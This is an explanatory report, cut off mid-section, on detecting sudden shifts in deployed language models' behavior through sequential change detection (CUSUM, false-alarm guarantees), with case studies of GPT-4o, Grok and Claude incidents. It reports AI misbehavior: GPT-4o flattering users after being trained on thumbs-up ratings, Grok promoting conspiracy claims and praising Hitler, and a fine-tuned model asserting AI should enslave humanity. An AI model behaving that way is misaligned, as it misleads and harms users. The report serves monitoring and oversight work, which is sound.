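# Detecting sudden shifts in the behavior of deployed AI models as fast as possible

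## What is a sudden shift in a model's behavior, and what does fast detection mean?

A sudden shift in behavior is a lasting change in how a deployed language model tends to respond. It sets in within hours or days and affects many conversations at once. For example, an April 2025 update to ChatGPT left the chatbot flattering its users, validating their doubts and fueling their anger, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Language models choose their words partly at random, so strange answers turn up all the time, and a single one is not a shift. A model has shifted when it flatters, refuses or insults more often than it did the week before in response to the same sort of request.

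Detecting a shift fast means noticing it soon after it begins, without raising so many false alarms that people stop reading them. Statisticians call this sequential, or quickest, change detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) lists uses ranging from power networks to epidemics. Unlike a retrospective analysis, which can search the whole record for a change, a monitor must decide after each new observation whether to raise an alarm or wait for more data.

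### The layers of a deployed model

A chatbot consists of much more than its model's weights, the numbers learned in training. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort the changes companies make after release by where they occur: in the model, in the system around it, or at the surface, where the chatbot and the paid programming interface (API) may differ.

A model's weights change when a company trains it further, or when the company stores the weights at lower precision to make the model cheaper to run. Further training can change how a model behaves on subjects the training didn't cover. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and the model then answered unrelated questions by asserting that AI should enslave humanity.

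The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company places before each conversation, usually hidden from the user. The company can edit it without training the model, and the change can take effect immediately. Safety filters, search tools and the rules that route requests to different models belong to the same layer.

Reasoning settings control how long a model reasons in writing before it answers. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model on medical advice and varied the share of harmful advice in the training data. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. An operator who shortens the reasoning to save money can therefore expose a shift that happened earlier in the weights. Changing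 the setting can also affect behavior by itself. Users of Claude Code, a programming assistant, found it less intelligent after Anthropic cut its default reasoning effort, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic's API was unaffected.

Finally, the hardware and software that serve a model can change its outputs while its weights stay the same. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) give the choice of graphics processor, compiler optimizations and routing errors as examples. InfoQ (2025) reported that misconfigured servers and a compiler fault were among the causes of degraded Claude outputs.

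A company can make any of these changes without changing the product's name. Of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only two publish a central list showing which dated version each general model name currently refers to. None publishes enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one its safety documents describe.

### A change in the model or a change in its users

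Behavior can also appear to shift when every layer has stayed the same, because the users have changed or have started to ask for different things. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates two kinds of change with a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from patients' records. If somewhat younger patients start coming to the hospital, the inputs change, but the tool still predicts well because it was trained on many such patients. If a new microbe appears that is especially severe in children, the relation between a patient's record and the outcome changes, and the tool needs retraining.

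For a chatbot, the corresponding question is whether users are sending a different mix of requests or the model is responding differently to the same requests. The mix does change over time. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), the share of conversations in which users were expressing themselves, rather than asking a question or requesting a task, rose by 15.7 percentage points among users in India between their first three active months and their last three. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's own research found that the share of interactions unrelated to work rose from 53 percent in June 2024 to 73 percent a year later.

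Such movement is enough to mislead a monitor. Suppose a model consistently flatters in 10 percent of its answers to work requests and 30 percent of its answers to other requests. If the share of other requests rose from 53 to 73 percent, the overall rate of flattery would rise from 20.6 to 24.6 percent, even though the model had not changed. An analyst can guard against this by comparing only requests of the same type, or by repeatedly sending the model the same fixed questions. But changes in the model can never be perfectly separated from changes in the requests. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) points out that users adapt their prompts to the responses they get, so a model that starts to flatter may encourage more personal conversations and thereby change the mix of requests.

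Changes also differ in speed. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) calls a drift abrupt when one distribution instantly replaces another. In a gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist for a while and the new one takes a growing share, roughly as when a company moves its users to a new version over a day or two. An incremental drift is a continuous change with no distinct before and after, as when people's requests evolve over a year.

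Fast detection is mainly about abrupt changes and quick rollouts. Slow drift makes it harder, because a monitor needs a stable reference to compare recent data against. If the reference stays fixed for a year, harmless changes in usage will eventually set off the alarm. A reference that rolls forward with the data can hide a real change, because once the reference and the recent data both come from after the change, there is no difference left to detect (Song, 2026, *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*).

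### From outputs to a stream of scores

Statistical methods can't measure "tone" or "values" directly, so the first step is to give each output a behavior score, a number that measures one trait. For refusal, the score may be 1 if the model refused and 0 if it complied. For toxicity, it may be a value between 0 and 1 from an automatic classifier. For flattery, it may be a grade from a judge model, a second language model that rates the first one's answers. The scores in order of arrival form the stream.

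In the simplest mathematical picture, the scores follow one probability distribution up to some unknown moment and a different one from then on. That moment is the change point, and the earlier distribution is the baseline. Analysts estimate the baseline from a calibration set, a sample of outputs collected before monitoring starts. The baseline has to be a whole distribution because scores vary even when the model hasn't changed. Most of this variation comes from the random choice of words, but some comes from the systems that run the model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks and recorded the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. Even these probabilities fluctuated around their averages. Kaplan therefore recommends first comparing a model with itself to learn how much apparent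 change is only noise.

The choice of score determines which shifts a test can detect. Song proves that if a change doesn't alter the distribution of a score, a test that uses only that score will detect the change no more often than it raises a false alarm. Tracking refusals, for example, may not reveal a change in flattery. Combining the traits into one score doesn't solve the problem. In Kaplan's experiments, an overall score across all the questions would have missed the shift, which was concentrated in a few traits.

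### False alarms and delay

Xie, Zou and colleagues simulate a stream of scores that average 0 for the first 500 observations and 0.1 afterwards, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout. The shift can't be seen in a plot of the scores. A detector called CUSUM adds up evidence for a change and raises an alarm when the running total crosses a threshold. With a threshold of 2, the alarm comes 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would make the detector react sooner, but it also causes a false alarm at observation 112.

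| | Threshold 2 | Threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Change point | 500 | 500 |
| First alarm | about 560 | 112 |
| Result | detection delay of 60 | false alarm |

An alarm before the change point is a false alarm. The detection delay is the number of observations, or the time, between the change point and the alarm. Sixty observations take two months at one reading a day and one second at sixty readings a second, so how quickly a monitor can detect a shift depends heavily on how often it scores outputs.

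The example is one run of a random process, and another run with the same threshold could take much longer, so researchers compare detectors by their averages. The average run length is the expected number of observations until a false alarm when nothing ever changes. A company that scores 1,000 conversations a day with an average run length of 10,000 should expect a false alarm about every ten days. The average delay usually includes only runs with no false alarm before the change. It can depend on when the change happens, so theorists often use the change point that makes it longest. A more pessimistic convention also assumes the earlier scores were those that make the delay longest.

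### Why a daily significance test is not enough

Checking a model every day with an ordinary significance test makes a false alarm likely within weeks. Suppose we compare each day's scores with the baseline and raise an alarm whenever the difference is significant at the 5 percent level. If nothing has changed, each test has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm. That is tolerable for one test, but over 20 independent daily tests the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. After 100 days it is above 99 percent.

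If an analyst reruns the test each day on all the data collected so far, false alarms still build up, but more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data. In *Always Valid Inference*, Johari and Pekelis (2015) describe the same habit among companies that compare two versions of a web page and stop as soon as the difference looks significant. They warn that this pushes the rate of false positives well above the stated level. A simulation in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) used survey data in which no effect existed and checked the results after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. Ordinary p-values severely inflated the false positive rate, while a method designed for continuous checking kept it below 5 percent over the whole run.

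### Two kinds of guarantee

Methods built for monitoring control false alarms over time, and they do so in one of two ways.

A minimum average run length requires that, if nothing changes, the time to a false alarm averages at least, say, 1,000 days. A detector that meets this target will probably still raise a false alarm eventually. In Song's example, a series of independent tests, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, meets the target exactly but is certain to raise one eventually. The target also allows frequent early false alarms. A detector that raised an alarm on the first day half the time, and otherwise waited 2,000 days, would meet it. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore adds limits on the chance of a false alarm by fixed times. The detectors of Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors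 for nonparametric sequential change detection*, have such a limit. With a target of 1,000 days, their chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days is at most 3 percent.

The stricter guarantee bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm. At a level of 5 percent, at least 95 of every 100 monitors watching unchanged models should never raise an alarm, which makes the average run length infinite. This guarantee slows detection because a fixed allowance of error has to cover every future day. Late days get very little of it, so the detector needs stronger evidence then. Saha and Ramdas find that the extra delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so each doubling of that time adds roughly the same number of observations. A compromise is to bound the chance of a false alarm over a set period, such as a year.

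The choice of guarantee depends partly on what happens after an alarm. If an engineer investigates, finds nothing and restarts the monitor, an occasional false alarm wastes only an afternoon, so it is natural to control the average run length. Someone who plans to publicly accuse a company of altering its model has more reason to accept the drawbacks of the stricter bound.

### Three kinds of observer

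The company that runs the model is in the best position to detect a shift quickly. It has logs of real conversations, which can arrive so fast that several thousand observations take little time to collect. It can also know when it changed the weights or the system prompt, and it can see the mix of requests and correct for it.

An outsider with paid access, such as a researcher, a regulator or a business that has built a product on the model, can't see other people's conversations but can choose which questions to send through the API. Each question costs money, which limits how many the outsider can send. The results may also not apply to the chatbot that the public uses, because it can have a different system prompt from the API. Six of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample also have legal terms that restrict benchmarking or may discourage outside evaluation.

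Ordinary users have no logs or calibration set, only their own conversations and their memory of how the model used to answer. But they see the product exactly as the company serves it, and they can notice behavior that nobody thought to score. Some users are unhappy every week, so there is always a baseline level of complaints. Anthropic found the early complaints about Claude Code hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

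## How were past shifts noticed, and how long did it take?

In most of the shifts that AI companies have publicly explained, users noticed something wrong before the company's own tests detected it. The bad behavior lasted from less than a day to about six weeks. The shortest cases were blatant and happened in public, while the longest involved a fault that at first affected less than 1% of requests.

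Four dates matter in each episode: when the company made the change, when people began to complain, when the company became convinced of a problem, and when it finished the fix. Companies rarely publish all four. Several of the best-documented episodes involve problems with the quality of a model's work, such as broken code, more than its tone or values. They are still relevant because they came from the same kinds of change and were hard to notice for much the same reasons.

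### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the next two days. By Sunday, April 27, they were convinced that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they didn't want to cause new problems. OpenAI therefore needed about three days to be sure of the problem and about five to finish the fix. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a great many people used the altered model despite this fairly quick response.

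The update had passed OpenAI's checks before release. It did well on the offline evaluations, which were fixed test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases tracked flattery. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had also tested the changes in the update separately, and each looked beneficial. The company's early assessment was that the combination may have made the model flatter users.

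The A/B test looked good for a different reason, which is that people often like answers that agree with them. In an A/B test, a company gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns, and a flattering model can do well on all of these. The update had also added the thumbs ratings to the model's training as a reward, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the signal that had been limiting flattery. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings could be expected to do well in a test that counted them. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time.

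OpenAI asks experienced staff to talk with each new model before launch, and only these testers noticed any hint of a problem. Some of them said the model felt slightly off, but they did not identify flattery as the cause, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these vague concerns against good test results and the approval of users who had tried the model, and decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

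The testers were right this time, but OpenAI did not publish how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so nobody can tell how reliable a warning their unease was. The company still said it would block launches over personality problems based on qualitative evidence such as testers' remarks, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to add tests for flattery and a trial phase with volunteers.

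### Grok, May and July 2025

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers people on the social network X, where anyone can read and repost its replies. A shift in its behavior can therefore become news within hours.

According to xAI, someone changed Grok's system prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* reports this account, which xAI posted on Thursday night. For a few hours that Wednesday, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) includes an example that begins with a baseball podcast asking about a player's statistics.

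xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one got around it, according to the statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company had given the same kind of explanation for an incident in February. Grok had also questioned the death toll of the Holocaust, and xAI did not clarify whether the same edit was responsible, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

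In a worse incident in July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to AFP's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025). In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced the behavior to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The update accidentally brought back old instructions about how Grok should interpret users' posts. It stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot on X.

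In this case too, users alerted xAI to the problem. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports that on Tuesday, Grok's account credited "the millions of users on X" with helping the company identify problems quickly. xAI apologized on Saturday.

The 16-hour figure assumes that the shift began when xAI says it did. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that the company had edited Grok's published instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI removed that instruction on Tuesday, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). If the weekend edit contributed to the posts, the shift began earlier and the delay was longer. Musk gave another explanation on July 9, saying that Grok had been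 too compliant with users' prompts. Outsiders could not test these competing explanations.

### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip and aims to give users the same quality on each. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains how the company failed to meet that aim in August 2025 because of three separate faults.

The first fault began on August 5, when Anthropic's systems started sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version with a much longer memory for text. At first this affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 engineers changed how traffic spreads across servers, a routine change that unintentionally made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of requests.

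The fault affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic explained that the routing was "sticky", so once a user had reached a wrong server, later messages in the exchange were likely to go there too. Some people therefore got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing unusual. At its peak, the fault affected 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service, and on Google's it affected less than 0.0004 percent.

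The second fault came from a misconfiguration on August 25 and occasionally made the models choose words or characters that should have been extremely unlikely. A user who asked a question in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and other users got obvious syntax errors in their code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The third fault arose at almost the same time, when Anthropic deployed new code for choosing the next word. The code exposed a hidden error in a compiler, the program that translates software into instructions for the chips, and the error sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word. Engineers had worked around a related problem in December 2024, and they removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the cause. The error appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated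 details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

Some users began complaining in early August. Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It undid the second fault on September 2 and deployed fixes for the other two on September 4. Engineers later noticed that complaints about an older model, Opus 3, also matched the compiler fault, and they reversed the change there on September 12. The routing fix did not reach all of Amazon's customers until September 18, more than six weeks after the fault began.

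Anthropic publicly confirmed two of the faults several days after its first fixes, in an incident log entry posted shortly after midnight UTC on September 9 (*Model output quality*, 2025). It announced on September 12 that it had found the root causes, and published the full explanation on September 17.

Anthropic gave several reasons why its tests had missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a model that occasionally picked a wrong word could still answer a test question correctly. The evaluations were also too noisy to distinguish a working system from a slightly broken one, and a fault in such a small share of traffic hardly changes an average. Anthropic ran regular evaluations but did not continuously test quality on the systems serving customers, where a routing error would show up. It has since said it will do so.

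Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic limits engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not read the exchanges that had gone wrong. The complaints they did see were inconsistent, because each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When negative reports jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change, which had seemed ordinary.

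Some engineers thought better behavioral tests were the wrong remedy. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), programmer Mike Hearn points to an apparent lack of unit tests, which check that a small piece of code gives the right result for a known input. Such a test might have caught the compiler error before it reached any user, although the error appeared so erratically that the test might have missed it. It would not have revealed that requests were going to the wrong servers.

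Users correctly noticed that Claude had become worse, but many guessed the wrong cause. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some speculated Anthropic was deliberately limiting quality or had secretly swapped its models. The company denied ever reducing quality because of demand and attributed the decline only to the faults.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

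Half a year later, Anthropic received a similar wave of complaints about Claude Code, this time caused by three changes to the product around the model. Each change affected different users.

The first shift was a cut in default reasoning effort on March 4. Anthropic knew from its tests that the change would make the model's work slightly less intelligent but waits much shorter, and it explained the choice to users inside the program. Users soon complained. The company tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on April 7 it reversed the decision.

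The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, but the program kept clearing it at every turn for the rest of the session. The model had less and less record of what it had been trying to do, and it seemed forgetful and repetitive to users. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

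The third change, on April 16, added a line to the system prompt asking the model to keep text between actions to 25 words or fewer and most final answers to 100 or fewer. Together with other changes to the prompt, the line made the model's code worse. Anthropic removed it on April 20.

The first two changes overlapped for twelve days, and the third began six days after the second ended. Users experienced them as one long decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes symptoms that varied widely with when people used the tool and which features they relied on. For example, the second change could affect only people who had left a session idle. Anthropic had begun investigating in early March, so the later two problems appeared while it was still trying to explain the first reports.

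The bug of March 26 got past human and automated code reviews, several layers of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, which few tests imitated. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had. The engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

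Anthropic had tested the new system prompt line for several weeks before release and found no loss of quality. After users complained, it investigated by running a broader set of evaluations while removing lines of the prompt one at a time. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company immediately withdrew the line. It credited the people who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with making the fixes possible.

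In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) writes that Anthropic's early messages implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic then described some of the changes as improvements that users had wanted. It published its full account on April 23, seven weeks after the first change.

### What outsiders measured

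A few outsiders tried to measure model behavior rather than rely on impressions. The tracker MarginLab runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day and publishes the share it completes. In an online discussion of the tracker in January 2026, Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, wrote that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the software around the model on January 26 and removed it on January 28. He thanked people for the report, but his message doesn't establish that the fault caused the decline recorded by the tracker or that the tracker led Anthropic to find the fault.

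In the same discussion, a co-author of SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tests, objected that 50 tasks once a day were too few and that much of the movement in the results could be due to chance or overloaded servers. The co-author recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Another participant replied that a tracker should register overloaded servers, since users have to put up with them too.

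The tracker's thresholds support the complaint about sample size. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that the completion rate must change by about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant over one day's 50 tasks, by 4.8 points over a week's 350, and by 2.3 points over four weeks' 1,400. The April change to the system prompt lasted four days. If it had lowered the completion rate by 3 points, about what Anthropic saw in its own evaluation, the tracker would have needed most of a month to confirm the drop.

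Stella Laurenzo analyzed the logs of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. TechDefused's *Anthropic pushes back on claims of Claude degradation as user complaints mount* reports that Laurenzo estimated the model was reasoning less deeply, and found that it was stopping early or retracing its steps more often. A member of the Claude Code team who posts as bcherny replied that Anthropic had begun hiding the model's reasoning from the screen, and that this did not affect the reasoning itself. A lack of visible reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the model had stopped reasoning. But Anthropic later confirmed that it had lowered the default effort and had mistakenly discarded earlier reasoning, both of which would produce symptoms like those in the logs. Laurenzo's conclusion was at least partly right, even if the estimate of depth was shaky.

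Other figures from that spring are harder to use. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47 percent drop in the quality of Claude's code, but Nolan repeats the number without the sample size or the dates compared. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 percent of its coding tasks, compared with 51 percent for the older Opus 4.1. These figures compare two different models, so they can't show whether either one changed after release.

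### Complaints with no confirmed cause

Many waves of complaints never get an official explanation. In September 2026, within days of the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, praise gave way to complaints that the model had become less intelligent, as the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026). Users writing in Chinese seemed to be the worst affected, and many believed that OpenAI was sending their requests to weaker models. On September 15, OpenAI released a new version of its app, which some users said reduced the problem but didn't fix it.

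The article gives no explanation from OpenAI. Its writer suggests a shortage of computing power or deliberate limits, and says that similar complaints follow almost every major release after a few days. Demand is high just after a launch, so a company may be short of capacity. But the complaints could also arise without any change in the model, because first impressions wear off and people who were impressed by easy tasks move on to harder ones.

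Users had one test that relied on more than impressions, a web page that gives them three random challenges to put to GPT-6 Astra and then analyzes the answers. Each model produces its own pattern of answers when asked for random numbers, so the answers can suggest which model produced them and could in principle expose a swap to a weaker model. But 快科技 reports no error rate for the page and no count of results, and people who already suspect a problem are the most likely to try it.

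Complaints can also outlast a confirmed fault. In May 2026, after Anthropic had removed the faulty line from Claude Code's prompt, users were still saying that Opus 4.7 had become worse. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* cites a post from May 12 with 1,582 views, which is thin evidence that many users felt this way. It also lists several days that month on which Anthropic logged raised error rates for the model, and someone whose requests fail may easily conclude that the model itself has declined. There may also have been another fault that nobody found. The complaints about Claude in early August 2025 had looked like ordinary grumbling too, so a company's silence is weak evidence that nothing changed.

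### The episodes compared

The dates below come from the companies, except in the last row. "Convinced" is the latest date the company could have accepted that there was a problem, which is often just the date it acted.

| Episode | Change introduced | First complaints | Company convinced | Fix complete | Deciding signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery, 2025 | April 24–25 | By April 27 | April 27 | About April 29 (5 days) | User feedback and internal signals |
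| Grok, "white genocide," 2025 | May 14 | May 14 | By May 15 | By May 15 (under 2 days) | Public replies on X |
| Grok, praise of Hitler, 2025 | July 7 | July 8 | July 8 | Bot disabled July 8 (16 hours) | Public replies on X |
| Claude, wrong servers, 2025 | August 5 | Early August | By September 4 | September 4–18 (30–44 days) | User reports |
| Claude, stray characters, 2025 | August 25 | No separate date | By September 2 | September 2 (8 days) | User reports |
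| Claude, compiler fault, 2025 | August 25–26 | No separate date | By September 4 | September 4–12 (9–18 days) | User reports |
| Claude Code, January 2026 | January 26 | No date given | By January 28 | January 28 (2 days) | Unclear |
| Claude Code, less reasoning, 2026 | March 4 | Soon after | By April 7 | April 7 (34 days) | User feedback |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning, 2026 | March 26 | No separate date | By April 10 | April 10 (15 days) | User reports |
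| Claude Code, shorter answers, 2026 | April 16 | No separate date | By April 20 | April 20 (4 days) | A broader set of tests |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Unknown | By mid-September | No confirmation | Unknown | None |

People outside the company supplied all or part of the deciding signal in eight of the ten confirmed episodes. The table can't show how often automated monitoring fails, because it is mostly missing the faults that a company's own monitor caught within minutes, which the company has little reason to explain publicly at length. It is also missing shifts that nobody ever noticed. The ten episodes come from only three companies, and a single investigation uncovered all three of the Claude faults of 2025. Given these limits, an average delay calculated from the table would mean very little.

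The time to a fix is also longer than the time to detection, sometimes much longer. Anthropic heard complaints about the reduced reasoning effort soon after March 4 but kept the setting for another month while it decided what to do, so a faster detector would have made little difference. The misrouted requests of August 2025 are a better argument for faster detection. The investigation began about three weeks after the fault did, and for most of that time Anthropic had complaints but no measurement to check them against.

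## How does a sequential detector work, and how fast can it be?

The standard sequential detector is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. It stores a single number, the running total of evidence, and does one small calculation per output. If we know exactly how the scores behave before and after the change, no other detector has a shorter worst-case delay.

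Suppose a classifier flags 5 percent of a chatbot's answers as flattering, and the company wants a quick warning if the share rises to 15 percent. The behavior score is 1 for a flagged answer and 0 for any other. For now, assume the scores are independent, so one answer's score doesn't help predict the next.

### How CUSUM adds up evidence

A flagged answer is three times as probable at a rate of 15 percent as at 5 percent. An unflagged answer is slightly less probable at the higher rate, by a factor of 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895. These factors are likelihood ratios. For independent answers they multiply, so their logarithms add. If f₀ is the baseline distribution and f₁ the distribution after the change, the evidence from one score x is

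z = ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

Each flagged answer therefore adds 1.10 to the total, and each unflagged answer subtracts 0.11.

If the change could only have happened at one known moment, we would add up z from that moment on. Since we don't know the moment, CUSUM uses whichever starting point gives the largest sum. It might seem that we would have to try every starting point again after each answer, but there is a shortcut. A new answer adds the same z to every sum already under way, so the largest stays the largest. If it falls below zero, we do better to drop it and start again. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, derive the resulting rule:

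Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ), with S₀ = 0

The alarm comes when S reaches the threshold h.

At the baseline rate, about one answer in twenty is flagged. A flagged answer raises the total from zero to 1.10, and ten unflagged answers in a row bring it back to zero. At a rate of 15 percent, about one answer in seven is flagged, so a little under half of each increase remains when the next flagged answer arrives. Thirty flagged answers among 200 would raise the total from zero to about 14.

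The same rule works on any score for which we can write down the two distributions. For example, *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies it to entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to find the step where a model's written reasoning shifts from uncertain to confident.

### Why false alarms are rare

If nothing changes, CUSUM's average run length is at least e to the power h. Wang and Xie's proof is easiest to follow as a story about a gambler.

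We can divide the stream into rounds, each starting with the total at zero and ending when the total falls below zero or reaches h. The gambler starts each round with $1, which triples after a flagged answer and is multiplied by 0.895 after an unflagged one. At the baseline rate this is a fair game, because 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 ≈ 1. The probability of turning $1 into eʰ dollars in a fair game is at most 1/eʰ, since otherwise the average winnings would exceed the original dollar. It therefore takes at least eʰ rounds on average to get a false alarm, and since each round lasts at least one answer, it also takes at least eʰ answers on average.

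To guarantee an average run length of one million, the company sets h to the natural logarithm of one million, about 13.8.

The guarantee is conservative. A typical losing round ends with about 90 cents left, so losing rounds provide little money to pay for wins, and wins are much rarer than the upper limit in the proof. Rounds also last about two answers on average, which lengthens the run further. A sharper formula from Wang and Xie gives an average run length of roughly 30 million in this example. By that formula, a threshold of about 10.4 would be enough for one million.

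Some of that safety margin may be needed, because the guarantee depends on an accurate baseline. If the true baseline were 6 percent and the company had estimated 5 percent, the average run length would fall from about 30 million to about 1 million. Dependence between answers can also cause false alarms. For example, one long conversation with a user who invites praise could produce a cluster of flagged answers that resembles a change. Xie argues that streams from language models usually have such dependence. Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM that calculates each z from the probability of a score given all the earlier ones. This version keeps CUSUM's good properties under certain conditions, but it needs a realistic model of how the scores depend on each other.

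### The limit on speed

Once the rate has risen to 15 percent, each answer adds an average of 0.15 × ln 3 + 0.85 × ln 0.895, or about 0.070, to the total. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the baseline, written D. At 0.070 per answer, the total reaches 13.8 after about 200 answers.

No detector can do much better when false alarms have to be very rare. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, established the limit:

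shortest possible delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D

Lorden showed that CUSUM approaches this limit as the average run length grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that CUSUM is optimal at all average run lengths, not only large ones. Both results are about worst-case delay. The worst case for CUSUM is a change that comes when its total is zero, because at any other time chance has already moved the total toward the alarm threshold.

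The delay grows logarithmically with the guarantee against false alarms, so raising that guarantee from one million answers to ten million adds only about 33 answers to the delay.

Small shifts take much longer to detect. If the share of flagged answers rises from 5 to 6 percent, D is about 0.001 and the formula gives a delay of about 14,000 answers, which is about 70 times as long for a shift a tenth as large. A better detector can't remove this difference. To detect small shifts sooner, the company would have to score more answers per hour or find a score that separates the old behavior from the new more sharply.

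Both delays are first-order approximations. Lorden's result holds in the limit as the average run length grows, and at practical run lengths the true delay can be well below the formula's value. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, calculated exact performance for scores that follow a bell curve. At an average run length of 10,000, the formula gives a delay of 74 observations for a shift of half a standard deviation, but CUSUM's worst-case average is 49. For a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, the formula gives 1,842 and the worst-case average is 605.

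The gap arises because a threshold of ln(average run length) is higher than necessary. In the flattery example, lowering the threshold until the actual average run length is one million would cut the delay from about 200 answers to about 140. For the rise to 6 percent, it would cut the delay from about 14,000 answers to roughly 6,000. The small shift would still take about forty times as long to detect as the large one.

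In the simulated run of Xie and colleagues, the alarm came 60 observations after the change, which was lucky. For the same shift and almost the same threshold, Moustakides and colleagues calculate a worst-case average delay of 243 observations and an average run length of only about 1,000.

### When the shift is not the expected one

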